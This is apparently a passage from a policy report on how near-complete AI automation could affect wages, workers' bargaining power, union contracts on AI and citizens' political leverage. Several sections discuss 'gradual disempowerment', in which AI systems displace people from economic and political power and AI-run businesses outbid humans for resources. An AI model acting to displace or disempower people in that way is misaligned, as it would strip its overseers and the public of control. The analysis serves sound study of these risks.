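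Current law is closer to the first column. According to Dynan and colleagues, a retiree's starting Social Security benefit follows wages, and after that the benefit follows prices. While wages keep up with productivity, new retirees share in economic growth. If wages collapsed while output rose sharply, the same rule would tend to lower starting benefits. People who had been out of work for years would also have earned smaller benefits. The historical record is more encouraging. Dynan and colleagues find that federal spending on benefits other than Social Security and the major health programmes has shown no trend relative to output over six decades. In effect, Congress has kept raising this spending as the country grew richer. It did so while most voters worked and paid taxes, which might not be true after automation.

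The table also assumes zero wages, which makes it more pessimistic than if it assumed a labour share of 3 percent. If output were ten times today's, 3 percent of it would average $67,000 per household, more than many households earn now. If the median household earned three quarters of that average, roughly the same ratio as today, it would have another $50,000 before tax. It would have none of this if the remaining jobs went to a small minority.

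The timing could matter to households as much as the final level. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario for AGI, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year. Suppose wages vanished and output grew at that rate from the start. Output would reach 1.3 times today's level after about a year and a half, and ten times after about 14 years. The median household would need about 11 years to get back to an income of $95,000 if transfers stayed at $23,000, or about six if they rose with output. In both cases it would probably have to sell assets to get through the early years, and would then own less than an eighth of average wealth when the economy became rich.

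## Workers' bargaining power with employers

This report has so far treated wages as set by competition, at either what one more worker adds to output or what a machine would cost to do the same work. But many people earn more than they could elsewhere because they can bargain with their employers, and they might hope to bargain for a share of what machines produce too.

In the bakery example, there was nothing to bargain over because the owner could find an identical worker the same day, and the worker could find an identical job. Most jobs aren't like that. A hospital that loses an experienced nurse may spend months finding another, and the nurse may have to move to another town for a similar job. Both lose if they part, so there is a range of pay that both would accept, and bargaining determines where in that range the wage falls.

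Employers often pay workers less than the extra revenue they bring in. Byambasuren (2025) estimates in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* that workers at the average German manufacturing plant receive 79 cents of each extra euro they bring in. In a fully competitive market, they would receive all of it.

### What the employer saves by agreeing

A simple formula describes the outcome:

**wage = outside option + worker's bargaining share × surplus**

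The worker's outside option is what they get if there is no agreement, such as pay from another job. Without the worker, the employer must buy a machine or give up the output, whichever costs less. The surplus from hiring the worker is that cost minus the worker's outside option.

Suppose a worker produces $100,000 a year, could get $30,000 elsewhere and receives half the surplus. If no machine can do the job, the surplus is $70,000 and the wage is $65,000. If a machine costs $90,000 a year, the surplus is $60,000 and the wage is $60,000. If the machine costs $35,000, the surplus is $5,000 and the wage is $32,500. If it costs $20,000, there is no deal, because the employer won't pay the worker more than that and the worker won't accept less than $30,000.

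The worker's productivity and negotiating skill stay the same throughout. But when the machine costs $35,000, even a worker who captured the whole surplus would earn only $35,000. A tougher negotiator or a stronger union can do little to raise pay when the employer would lose so little by replacing the worker.

The outside option can change too. It might fall to $10,000 if machines also take over the other jobs this worker could do, or rise to $40,000 if the worker gains some other means of support. The table shows the wage in each case, with half the surplus still going to the worker.

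| Yearly cost of a machine | Outside option $10,000 | Outside option $30,000 | Outside option $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine can do the job | $55,000 | $65,000 | $70,000 |
| $90,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $65,000 |
| $35,000 | $22,500 | $32,500 | No deal |
| $20,000 | $15,000 | No deal | No deal |

Near-complete automation would probably move people down and to the left in this table. They might still have jobs, but only because they had no better option.

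A basic income would restore workers' bargaining power less directly than people sometimes suggest when they argue that it would let workers refuse bad jobs. Unemployment benefit stops when someone takes a job, so a benefit of $15,000 makes refusing work $15,000 more attractive. A basic income of $15,000 adds the same amount whether the person works or not, so the wage in the formula doesn't change for someone who cares only about money.

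A basic income could still raise the outside option indirectly. People with some income can take longer to look for a better job, and may put a higher value on their free time. They can also hold out longer in a dispute, which could increase their share of the surplus. If a basic income led the worker above to refuse anything under $40,000, the wage would rise by $5,000 as long as machines cost $90,000. Once machines are cheap, however, a basic income helps mainly by adding to workers' income and only slightly by strengthening their bargaining position. If machines cost $35,000, the same worker would turn the job down and live on the alternative. For the worker who earns $15,000 because machines cost $20,000, the basic income doubles total income without any bargaining.

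### Machines that employers could buy but haven't

In the example, a $90,000 machine lowers the wage by $5,000 even though the employer never buys it. *Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2021) includes this threat of automation in a model of the American labour market between 1985 and 2018. In the model, workers are scarce during a boom, which would normally help them get large raises. But firms are also more willing to automate jobs they can't fill, so they can refuse those raises, and pay rises less than it otherwise would.

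Leduc and Liu use the model to explain why the number of vacancies per unemployed person fluctuates about 37 times as much as real wages. When they remove the option to automate, the ratio falls to about 9. This is weaker support for the model than it seems, because they fitted the full model to the data that give the ratio of 37. They also study booms and recessions rather than long-run trends. In the model, the option to automate also benefits workers, because it makes a vacancy more valuable to a firm, so firms create more vacancies.

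Studies that test more directly for the threat of automation reach different conclusions about where it matters. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, finds in American survey data that people in jobs that are easier to automate earn less, even where nobody has automated those jobs, and that the effect is larger where unions are stronger. Byambasuren finds that exposure to robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker. Both findings could be true, because union members have more extra pay to lose, but a strong union may also be able to stop an employer from acting on the threat. Byambasuren also cites a study of French manufacturers in which information technology had little effect on workers' bargaining power. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its size.

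### Strikes and the workers who are still needed

A large firm loses very little when one worker walks out, but it may have to shut down if everyone walks out together. A strike therefore raises what the employer loses by refusing workers' demands, but it works only if the employer can't quickly replace the strikers with other people or machines.

Partial automation can make a strike more powerful. Suppose a port terminal earns $20 million a year and employs 100 people, all of them essential. A strike costs it about $55,000 a day, or $550 per striker. If machines then take over 90 of the jobs and the terminal can't run without the other ten workers, those ten can cause the same daily loss, or $5,500 per striker.

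The people who do the last 3 percent of work in a largely automated economy could gain the same kind of leverage, though the median household probably wouldn't include any of them. These workers could lose that leverage even if machines got no better, because employers could hire displaced workers instead. At the terminal, the 90 people who lost their jobs know the work and would be glad to have it back.

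The American dockworkers' dispute of 2024–25 shows how much workers can win while employers still need them. In October 2024, 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) stopped work at ports on the East and Gulf coasts. These ports take 45 percent of American imports and handle $500 million to $4 billion worth of goods a day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Dockworkers across East and Gulf coasts reach six-year contract*. That is $11,000 to $89,000 per striker per day. The actual losses were smaller, because most of the goods would have arrived eventually, but they were still very large compared with a docker's pay.

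The strike lasted three days. The employers, represented by the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), agreed to raise the top basic wage by 62 percent, from $39 an hour to $63 by October 2029, as USMX's *Master Contract* sets out. The union went back to work on condition that the two sides also settle the question of automation by mid-January.

They did so with a week to spare. A source close to the talks told Fortune (2025) that the ports gained more freedom to introduce new technology but had to hire new workers when they did, and that full automation was ruled out. The ILA exaggerates when it describes this as "full protection against automation". According to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*, the contract lets employers bring in limited automated equipment if they also guarantee union jobs. It also includes a technology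 committee and a system of audits.

Hollywood's writers needed much longer to reach a deal. Before their 2023 strike, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) proposed barring studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology instead, Vice reported. The strike lasted 148 days (WGA, 2023).

The writers got most of what they had asked for on AI. Under the deal, as the WGA summarises it:

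- AI can't write or rewrite scripts, and studios can't use AI-generated material to reduce a writer's credit.
- Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't make them use it.
- Companies must tell writers if any material they hand over came from AI.

The deal also set a minimum number of writers for most series. A season of 13 or more episodes needs at least six, unless one person writes all of it. Like the dockworkers' rule on new hires, this makes employers pay for people whether or not a machine could do the work.

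A new contract in 2026 kept these protections. It also requires companies to notify the union in writing if they license scripts to train commercial AI systems, though the union can then only request a discussion, according to the WGA. The contract raises minimum pay by a modest 10.5 percent over four years. The union's western president said writers had won the deal "in the face of industry contraction" (WGA, 2026).

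A contract can control how a studio makes a series, but it can't require the studio to make one, and it doesn't bind a company that hasn't signed it. If such companies could produce popular films without writers, the studios would have to compete with them, and the surplus that the writers share would shrink. Both contracts also run out in 2030, when the unions will have to negotiate again with employers who may have much better machines. A strike might then cost those employers far less than it did in 2023 or 2024.

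### How much bargaining power has mattered for pay

American workers were losing bargaining power long before the recent advances in AI. Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, use data on individuals, industries and states to show that where workers have less power, wages tend to be lower and profits take a larger share of income. They attribute this loss of power to the decline of private-sector unions, a lower real minimum wage, pressure from shareholders and "ruthless" management.

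The main rival explanation is that firms gained power over their customers, which would also raise profits at workers' expense. According to a Brookings summary, Stansbury and Summers reply that greater monopoly power is hard to reconcile with the large falls in unemployment and inflation over the same period. Weaker bargaining power among workers would explain both falls, because unemployment can drop further before employers have to offer inflationary raises.

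The evidence is less clear about why the labour share fell. Leduc and Liu cite research that attributes much of the fall to offshoring, and other research that attributes about half of the fall across 59 countries to cheaper machinery. Both also weaken workers' bargaining power, because a firm that can move a factory abroad or buy a cheap machine has less to lose from a dispute. It is therefore difficult to tell how much of the unions' loss of power had political causes and how much came from employers finding alternatives.

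The OECD paper *Automation and occupational wage trends* suggests that if American union coverage had stayed at its 1984 level, pay in highly routine jobs might have kept pace with pay in low-wage jobs until 2015 instead of falling behind. But it also finds that such pay gains may increasingly lead to job losses in the occupations that are easiest to automate.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that automation tends to remove the jobs in which workers have bargained most successfully. Suppose two workers could each earn $30,000 a year elsewhere. One packs boxes for $30,000, and the other welds for $45,000 because of a union contract. If a machine that can do either job costs $40,000 a year, the firm will replace the welder and keep the packer. This replacement is also wasteful, because the firm spends $40,000 to free a worker whose labour is worth only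 $30,000 elsewhere.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1980 and 2016 automation pushed American workers out of jobs that paid about 35 percent more than they could earn elsewhere. Within the groups most exposed to automation, wages fell most for people between the 70th and 95th percentiles, who were most likely to hold such jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52 percent of the growth in wage inequality between groups of workers to automation. Lost bargaining gains, in the form of above-market pay, account for only 10 of those 52 percentage points, and lower demand for the workers' labour accounts for the other 42.

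The model also treats the extra pay as fixed, so the welder can't save the job by accepting $39,000, even though, going by the formula above, both sides would prefer that to parting. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their result wouldn't hold if firms and workers bargained efficiently over pay and jobs together. Byambasuren notes that unions and employers rarely bargain over the number of jobs, and American workers did move out of the better-paid jobs, so pay evidently didn't adjust enough to keep them. In an actual dispute, some workers would probably accept lower pay and others would lose their jobs.

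### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The best recent data on AI and jobs come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American employees. It finds no widespread job losses up to June 2026. But from November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10 percent in less exposed ones. Employment of this age group in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. More experienced workers show no comparable gap.

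The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Base pay hardly changed. Starting pay for young recruits was not clearly related to AI exposure. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true of all ages.

AI may still have weakened some workers' bargaining power. Base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime and shares in the company, which matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI, and employers may be slow to change salaries. Pay can also rise when machines take over the easier parts of a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these gains may have offset the losses from automating expert tasks.

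Pay records also can't include people whom firms never hired. In the formula, a firm and a worker make no deal if a machine costs less than the worker's outside option. This would reduce the number of jobs in the data without changing the pay of people who have one. The figures are consistent with this, but they don't show it. To test it, researchers would need to know what each applicant could have earned elsewhere and what using AI instead would have cost the firm.

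It isn't certain that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. The gap they find between the most and least exposed occupations shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points when they allow for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. It is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

If AI is responsible, the usual ways of bargaining wouldn't help these young people much, because they can't threaten to withhold work from a firm that hasn't hired them. The dockworkers' union made ports promise to take on new workers, but a 23-year-old applying for a first job in programming usually has no union to secure such a promise.

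## Citizens' bargaining power with governments and owners

People whom no firm will hire can still vote for higher transfers. In the earlier projections, once output reached ten times today's level, a household that owned nothing would receive $230,000 a year if transfers had grown with the economy and $23,000 if they had stayed at their current level. Several writers on AI doubt such households could get the larger sum. They think governments and owners have shared output with ordinary people mainly because they needed them.

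### How the argument developed

In an early version of the bargaining-power argument, as Trammell and Patel summarise it, industry gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise, which helped democracy spread. Garfinkel (2021) infers that if AI takes away workers' economic power, they will lose their political power too.

*The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 essay, focuses more on owners. Its title refers to Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. Industrial machines multiply what a worker can do but produce nothing without workers, so owners have needed them. AGI with capable robots would produce without them. If 10,000 people owned all of it, they could trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. A basic income funded by a tax on these owners would then depend on their kindness.

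Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. A rentier state lives mainly on resource income rather than taxes on its people's work, so it gains little revenue from better schools and has less reason to build them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in the same position. Drago and Laine also expect social mobility to stop, because even exceptionally talented people could no longer rise by doing what machines can't. In a chapter that grew out of Laine's earlier writing on capital after AGI, they warn that whoever held power at the time might keep it permanently.

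*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary people could lose power even if no person or machine plots to exclude them. Firms hand decisions to AI because rivals who do so earn more, and governments do it to save money and keep up with other countries. Each step may look sensible. The paper also points out that officials, judges and soldiers can now refuse to carry out a policy, but AI could replace them too. It argues that taxing AI to pay citizens would not restore the balance of power, because people would depend on the state instead of on employers, which would give the state leverage over them.

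Put together, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Ordinary people have received a share of output because powerful people needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and consumers.
2. Near-complete automation would end that need.
3. Votes, courts and the threat of revolt would not replace it.
4. The people in control would not share enough unprompted.
5. So most people would be poor, however much the machines produced.

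If votes, courts and revolt all failed and the people in control were ungenerous, most people would be poor regardless of why democracy spread. The argument's claim about why democracy spread matters because it is the main reason to expect votes, courts and revolt to fail.

### Why ordinary people have had a share

The best-known theory behind the historical premise comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. Suppose a crowd outside a palace demands bread. The ruler can promise bread every year, but has little reason to keep the promise once the crowd has gone home. Giving people the vote makes the promise harder to break. A ruler who seriously fears a revolt may offer the vote because the crowd won't accept a promise alone.

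Elites also resist democracy less when they have less to lose from it. Voters can divide a large estate among the people who farm it, but a car factory would lose most of its value if divided, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners benefit, too, when taxes pay for schools that train their workers.

Near-complete automation could reverse all of this. Owners would have less reason to fear a revolt if machines guarded them, and they would stand to lose more in elections if most voters lived on transfers. They would no longer get skilled workers in return for their taxes.

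Military history offers some support for this argument. Drago and Laine describe research by McInnes and colleagues on bronze and iron weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth then became less concentrated.

But people also have other reasons to share. Drago and Laine themselves cite the moral and political ideas of the Enlightenment, and the fact that rich societies can afford to help the poor, which most earlier societies could not. AI would strengthen the second reason. In *AI & Jobs*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, adds that the share of resources going to welfare and charity kept growing even as armies became smaller and more technical. If fear of an armed population were the main reason for sharing, the change in armies should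 have slowed that growth.

A defender of the premise can reply that governments still needed those people as workers and taxpayers, so we have not yet seen what happens in a modern state when every kind of need for people disappears at once. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that we underestimate this dependence because we have never seen its absence. The reply is fair, but it also means we can't tell from the record of modern democracies how much of people's share came from being needed. The premise is probably partly true, but nobody knows to what extent.

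### Whether anyone would still need them

The federal government needs workers now because much of its revenue comes from taxes on pay. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies approached oil's share in those two countries, a government could lose most of its other taxpayers without much damage to its budget.

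Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for soldiers and police limits governments in two ways. A government can't badly mistreat the population it recruits from, and the recruits can refuse orders. Both limits weaken as machines replace soldiers and police.

With 97 percent of labour automated, the few people still doing essential work might have as much leverage as the last ten workers at the port terminal, but they might use it to raise their own pay rather than everyone's transfers.

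*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that stories of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people still did a third of the work, governments and owners would need many of them. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment must become complete, but it doesn't apply to an economy where 97 percent of work is already automated.

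### Whether owners need customers

Consumers account for about 70 percent of American spending. A company that sells phones to 200 million people would lose sales if most of them had no money, so its owners might support a basic income out of self-interest. People often raise this as a decisive objection to the bargaining-power argument.

Saint-Paul (2025) models the bargaining-power argument in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*. Everyone in the model buys products in the same order, necessities first, and stops when their money runs out. Each product has one owner with an efficient way of making it. AI replaces all skilled workers, so everyone earns the same basic wage for unskilled work. The owners decide policy.

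Suppose the wage is $120, and each product sells for $10 and costs $5 to make. People can afford the first 12 products. If the government then taxes profits at 40 percent and divides the money equally among the workers, each gets $30, which is enough for three more products.

| Per worker | No tax | 40% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $120 | $150 |
| Products bought | 12 | 15 |
| Profit on each of products 1 to 12, after tax | $5 | $3 |
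| Profit on each of products 13 to 15, after tax | $0 | $3 |
| Profit of all owners, after tax | $60 | $45 |

The owners of the three extra products gain $9 in total, because without the tax they would have no customers. The owners of the first 12 products lose $24. Saint-Paul shows that if owners compete to buy politicians' support, the makers of necessities outbid the others and the tax is zero.

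Owners as a group lose because they pay for the customers' purchases. If they give somebody $10 and that person spends it on a product that cost $5 to make, the owners get their $10 back but are out the $5. Customers are worth having only if their money comes from somewhere else, as it does when another firm pays them to work. Leicht reaches the same conclusion without a model. If the government stopped paying welfare and cut the taxes that funded it, total spending would stay about the same, because the owners could spend the money themselves. A temporary slump might follow, but lower interest rates or other tax changes could counter it.

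Owners would also have plenty to buy from one another, even without a mass market. Drago and Laine mention land, energy, computing and robots, and imagine rich people paying for a colony on Mars.

Saint-Paul's model leaves some room for the objection. If a single luxury maker controlled policy, it would choose a tax just high enough for people to afford its product. If the government couldn't collect that much, the maker might prefer to ban AI and keep skilled workers in their jobs. Owners might also support a ban if they valued staying in business for its own sake. These owners could be useful allies during the transition, when many fortunes still depended on selling to ordinary people. But they would have less reason to help once they had moved their money into businesses that sold to other owners.

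### Votes

The most obvious way for people without work to secure an income is to vote for it. In the first section's hypothetical economy, where output doubled and most income went to capital, a 30 percent tax on capital income would raise the median household's income from 31 to 81. Most voters would gain from such a tax, and they could vote for it whether or not they had jobs.

Trammell and Patel think redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now worry that high taxes will discourage hard work and enterprise, but that would matter much less if machines did both. People also tend to see large incomes from inherited wealth as less deserved than large incomes from work. The main difficulty Trammell and Patel see is that owners could move new investment abroad, since robot factories could run almost anywhere.

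People who doubt that elections would be enough mostly do so because they doubt democracy would last. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) argues that modern democracies arose in unusual conditions that may not continue. Drago and Laine cite a finding by Freedom House, which monitors political rights, that global freedom declined in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row.

Kulveit and colleagues expect a subtler change. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain what existing laws meant. Voters would then find government harder to understand or criticise. This is plausible, but it isn't clear why it would make people poor. Voters can notice that their monthly payment has shrunk, and vote against the party that cut it, without understanding every regulation.

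Kulveit and colleagues also note that a government would risk less by taking rights away. An American president who cancelled an election today would have to worry about strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refused orders. If machines did nearly all the work and guarded the government, those worries would largely disappear. Votes would still be powerful as long as the people in charge respected the results, but they would have less reason to do so.

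Even so, elections can still be useful, and Drago and Laine agree. They expect autocracies to neglect their people once AI replaces labour, but they see strong democratic institutions and an economy that still depends on people as the two main ways for a country to avoid this. For the United States, premise 3 is therefore mainly a claim that democracy would break down, not that a working democracy would fail to help people.

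### Courts

Courts can make a government pay the benefits that the law promises, but they usually can't stop lawmakers from changing the law. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that workers have no property right to future Social Security benefits, even if they have paid the taxes for years. The Constitution protects property more firmly, since the government must compensate owners when it takes their property. A household with shares would therefore be in a stronger legal position than one living on benefits.

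At present, courts protect the property even of people whose work nobody needs, such as heirs who have never had a job. According to *The benevolence of the butcher*, this protection probably would not last. If a few people controlled access to the AI systems, everyone else's shares would be worthless. Leicht makes a similar argument about plans to give everyone a portion of the world's computing capacity, which the people in charge could later take away.

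A government that took shares from ordinary households would also alarm rich investors who didn't control any AI. These investors would have good reasons to defend property rights in court, and small shareholders might benefit from the rulings. The protection would be weaker if the law distinguished between large and small holdings, and it wouldn't help people who owned nothing.

### Revolt and the power to destroy

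If governments ignored both votes and courts, people could still revolt, as people without a vote often have. Drago and Laine cite research by Eibl and Hertog which found that threats of revolt led rulers of several oil states, including Oman, to create welfare states. But they don't think this would protect people after AGI. A ruler who makes concessions out of fear can withdraw them when the danger has passed. AI would also help governments detect plots early, and cheap armed drones could defeat an uprising. Whether an army of machines would obey any order is part of a wider question about aligned AI.

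Trammell and Patel suggest that people who aren't needed for production might still have bargaining power if they could destroy a great deal, for example with an engineered virus. A society could try to give everyone enough of this power to have a say, but not enough for anyone to destroy the world. Trammell and Patel compare this to how people took up going to the gym, rather than returning to physical labour, when work stopped keeping them fit.

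A commenter on the essay who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* raises two problems. A virus kills people, so it would be a weak threat against a government that ran mostly on machines. If the threat did work, the government would see a large, free population as a danger and try to reduce it.

The threat is also a poor way to divide income. A strike works only if many people join, so its demands tend to be ones they share. A virus could give the same power to one person with a private grievance. If a million people could each do terrible damage, the government could not satisfy all their demands, and most citizens would probably want the government to disarm them. Trammell and Patel don't explain how to give a majority this kind of power without also giving it to a lone extremist.

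### Whether owners and officials would share anyway

Even people with no bargaining power might do well if others chose to support them, and that support could be cheap. In an economy with ten times today's output, paying every household $95,000 a year, about what a household in the middle fifth has now, would take 4.2 percent of output. With a hundred times today's output, it would take 0.4 percent.

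Barnett and colleagues expect welfare and charity to pay for a good life after full automation. As Leicht explains their case, societies have redistributed a growing share of resources for centuries, and AI would make the goods people need much cheaper. Leicht finds the trend hard to dismiss but doubts it would be enough. The United States recently made deep cuts to its foreign aid, which was already well under 1 percent of national income and by many accounts saved lives. The people who lost aid were foreigners with no vote in American elections, which shows that a program's low cost does little to protect recipients who can't enforce their claims.

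Leicht also doubts that a good life would become as cheap as one might expect. Someone with a modest income today could easily afford everything a coal miner had in 1900, but can no longer buy that way of life, because houses, medicines and schools have changed and the modern versions often cost more.

Drago and Laine add that a government that taxed AI companies to pay a basic income might fall behind a competing country that didn't. How far behind depends on whether the payments grow. Suppose two countries have ten times today's American output per household, invest 40 percent of it and grow by 20 percent a year. One of them starts paying each household $95,000 a year and takes all the money from investment, so its growth rate falls in proportion to its investment. If the payment stays at $95,000, it takes a smaller share of output every year, and the country's economy ends up about 11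 percent smaller than the other's, or roughly seven months behind. If the payment rises with output, so that it always takes 4.2 percent of it, the economy is 41 percent smaller after 30 years and the gap continues to widen.

Military rivalry might therefore discourage a government from giving people a constant share of a fast-growing economy, but it's a weak reason for letting them fall below today's standard of living.

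The remaining issue is how much rich people influence governments. In the most famous American study, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared what the government did on 1,779 policy proposals with what people at different incomes wanted. After accounting for the views of affluent people and organised interest groups, they found that the average citizen's views had almost no separate effect on the outcome.

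Critics reply that this overstates the influence of the rich. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) re-examined the same proposals and found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about nine tenths of them. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time, only slightly more often than the middle. The "affluent" in these data are people at the 90th percentile of income, many of whom are salaried professionals and not owners of large companies, so the study doesn't measure how much influence billionaires have.

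The critics may be right about the past, but that is not very reassuring about the future. An accountant and an electrician agree on many policies partly because both live on wages, pay taxes on them and worry about losing them. If most people lived on transfers and a few lived on profits, the two groups would disagree about the most important item in the budget. Middle-income voters would then have to win more often in disagreements with the rich, where the evidence for their influence is weakest.

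In Saint-Paul's model, owners who can buy policy choose a tax of zero, but a typical worker who controlled the tax would always choose a positive one. If the owners of necessities expect popular pressure to force high taxes after AI arrives, they try to block AI. The model assumes everyone is selfish, so it can't be used to predict whether goodwill would make up for what workers lose when the tax is zero.

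### Immediate poverty, slow erosion or secure plenty

Leicht distinguishes three views of what would happen after full automation. They differ in why people have a share of output now.

| View | Why ordinary people have a share now | What happens without the need for labour |
|---|---|---|
| Thin veneer | They can strike, withhold taxes or revolt | Owners and governments soon reduce them to subsistence or less |
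| Thick veneer | Such threats helped to create institutions that habits and shared values now help to sustain | Support continues for some time, then erodes and is hard to restore |
| Deep utopia | Most people want others to live well when it costs them little | Welfare and charity grow with the economy |

Leicht favours the thick veneer. Laws and agencies tend to outlast the conditions that produced them, so benefits wouldn't stop as soon as the last jobs disappeared. But people support the welfare state partly because they can imagine needing it. A worker who has never claimed unemployment benefit may know somebody who has, and both of them pay in. An owner whose family hadn't worked for two generations might see recipients only as people who contributed nothing. Benefits could then be cut by small amounts at first, with the suggestion that recipients should be grateful for what remained.

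Erosion of this kind could be slow. If a household received $230,000 a year and the government cut the real value by 5 percent annually, the payment would fall below the $95,000 that the middle fifth has now after about 17 years, and to today's $23,000 after about 45. Kulveit and colleagues also allow for a long period of "relative disempowerment", in which people stay rich while losing influence over the economy. People would become poor only if this turned into "absolute disempowerment", for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers stopped making goods that only humans need.

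The premises don't establish that most Americans would become poor soon after automation. That would require democratic institutions to fail quickly and the people who took control to refuse to share even a few percent of output. The argument includes reasons why this could happen, but little evidence that it would happen at once. If the premises are true, however, prosperity would be less secure, because most of what now forces governments to correct their mistakes would be gone.

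The bargaining-power argument best supports the conclusion that a good income would be insecure. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that a government makes severe cuts to transfers. If voters can reverse the cuts within five years, people will be poor about 5 percent of the time. If nobody can reverse them, the chance that people have become permanently poor is 39 percent after 50 years and 63 percent after a century. To keep that chance below 5 percent over 50 years, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.1 percent.

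## Evidence from people whose labour was not needed

If powerful people shared output only with those whose work they needed, everyone else would already be poor. Some are, but others live better than most workers. Three groups help test the claim: citizens of countries that depend on oil revenue, people in democracies who don't work, and people who rely on foreign aid. These cases differ from an economy where machines do 97 percent of the work mainly because somebody's labour is still essential in all of them.

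### How oil income frees rulers from taxpayers

A rentier state that lives on oil needs only a few engineers and drillers, and can hire them from abroad. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes several ways oil income could help autocrats. They can tax people lightly or not at all, so fewer people demand a say in how the government spends its money. They can keep potential opponents content with jobs and favours, and pay for police and soldiers to suppress the rest. Growth based on oil may also fail to bring the social changes that tend to make countries democratic.

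Not everyone accepts the part about taxes. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand accountable government. Harsh taxes had caused revolts, but not pressure for democracy.

To test the overall claim, Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian, even after allowing for other differences, and this also held outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar association with authoritarian rule, but exports of other commodities did not. This fits the bargaining-power argument, because mines and oil wells employ few people and much of their income goes to the state, while growing crops for export takes many workers and most of the money goes to private farmers and traders.

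But oil countries might be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800, in a 2008 study later published as *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found no tendency for oil or minerals to hold back democracy.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis on the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. For most of those two centuries, rulers had hardly any oil income to spend. Only four countries produced at least $100 of oil per person in 1949 (at 2007 prices), compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate.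 After 1980, countries without oil did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers, or five times the rate if "oil producer" means a country producing at least $500 of oil per person.

Haber and Menaldo also looked at 53 countries that relied on natural resources. Most became more democratic over time, so Haber and Menaldo concluded that resources had helped democracy or made no difference in 45 of them. Andersen and Ross reply that countries without oil moved much further towards democracy over the same years.

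Researchers still disagree about whether oil income hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent find no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy (*Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*). *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their peers. The change around 1980, soon after governments took control of oil income, is fairly good evidence that this income has helped autocrats. But other events in the same period, such as the collapse of Soviet power in Eastern Europe, helped many countries without much oil become democratic.

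Oil may help autocrats survive without turning democracies into autocracies, and the United States would start as a democracy. These studies also measure political rights, not incomes, so we can't learn from them whether rulers who don't need taxpayers leave them poor. But oil was rarely the whole economy. Most people in these countries still farmed, traded or served in the army, and rulers still needed some of them. If machines did all of that too, the effect on politics could be much larger than in the oil data.

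### Rich and poor citizens of oil states

Barnett and colleagues offer Qatar as a preview of life after full automation, with machines in the place of its migrant workers and all of humanity in the place of its citizens. Migrants make up roughly 94 percent of Qatar's workforce. Only citizens can receive most of the government's welfare benefits. Their minimum pension is over $5,700 a month, and they can retire early at 50.

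Qatari citizens did not win these benefits by voting. The country is a monarchy, and in 2024 it gave up elections to its advisory council after holding them once. The economy also needs little of the citizens' work. It does need migrants' work, but the minimum wage Qatar set in 2021 was only about $275 a month, plus food and housing. Employers can easily replace a migrant with another from a poorer country, so each has little bargaining power.

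Qatar therefore shows that a government can provide generously for people who have neither essential jobs nor real votes. Qatar can afford this because its output of around $220 billion comes to more than $600,000 for each of its perhaps 350,000 citizens. American output per person would have to grow about sevenfold to match that.

However, Qatar's ruling family does need citizens as officials, officers and political allies, in a country where foreigners outnumber citizens by about eight to one. AI could replace the officials and officers and make the allies less important. The comparison also assumes that the median American would be in the position of a Qatari citizen. If a small group controlled the machines and saw everyone else as outsiders, the median American might be more like a Nepali who never got a job in Qatar.

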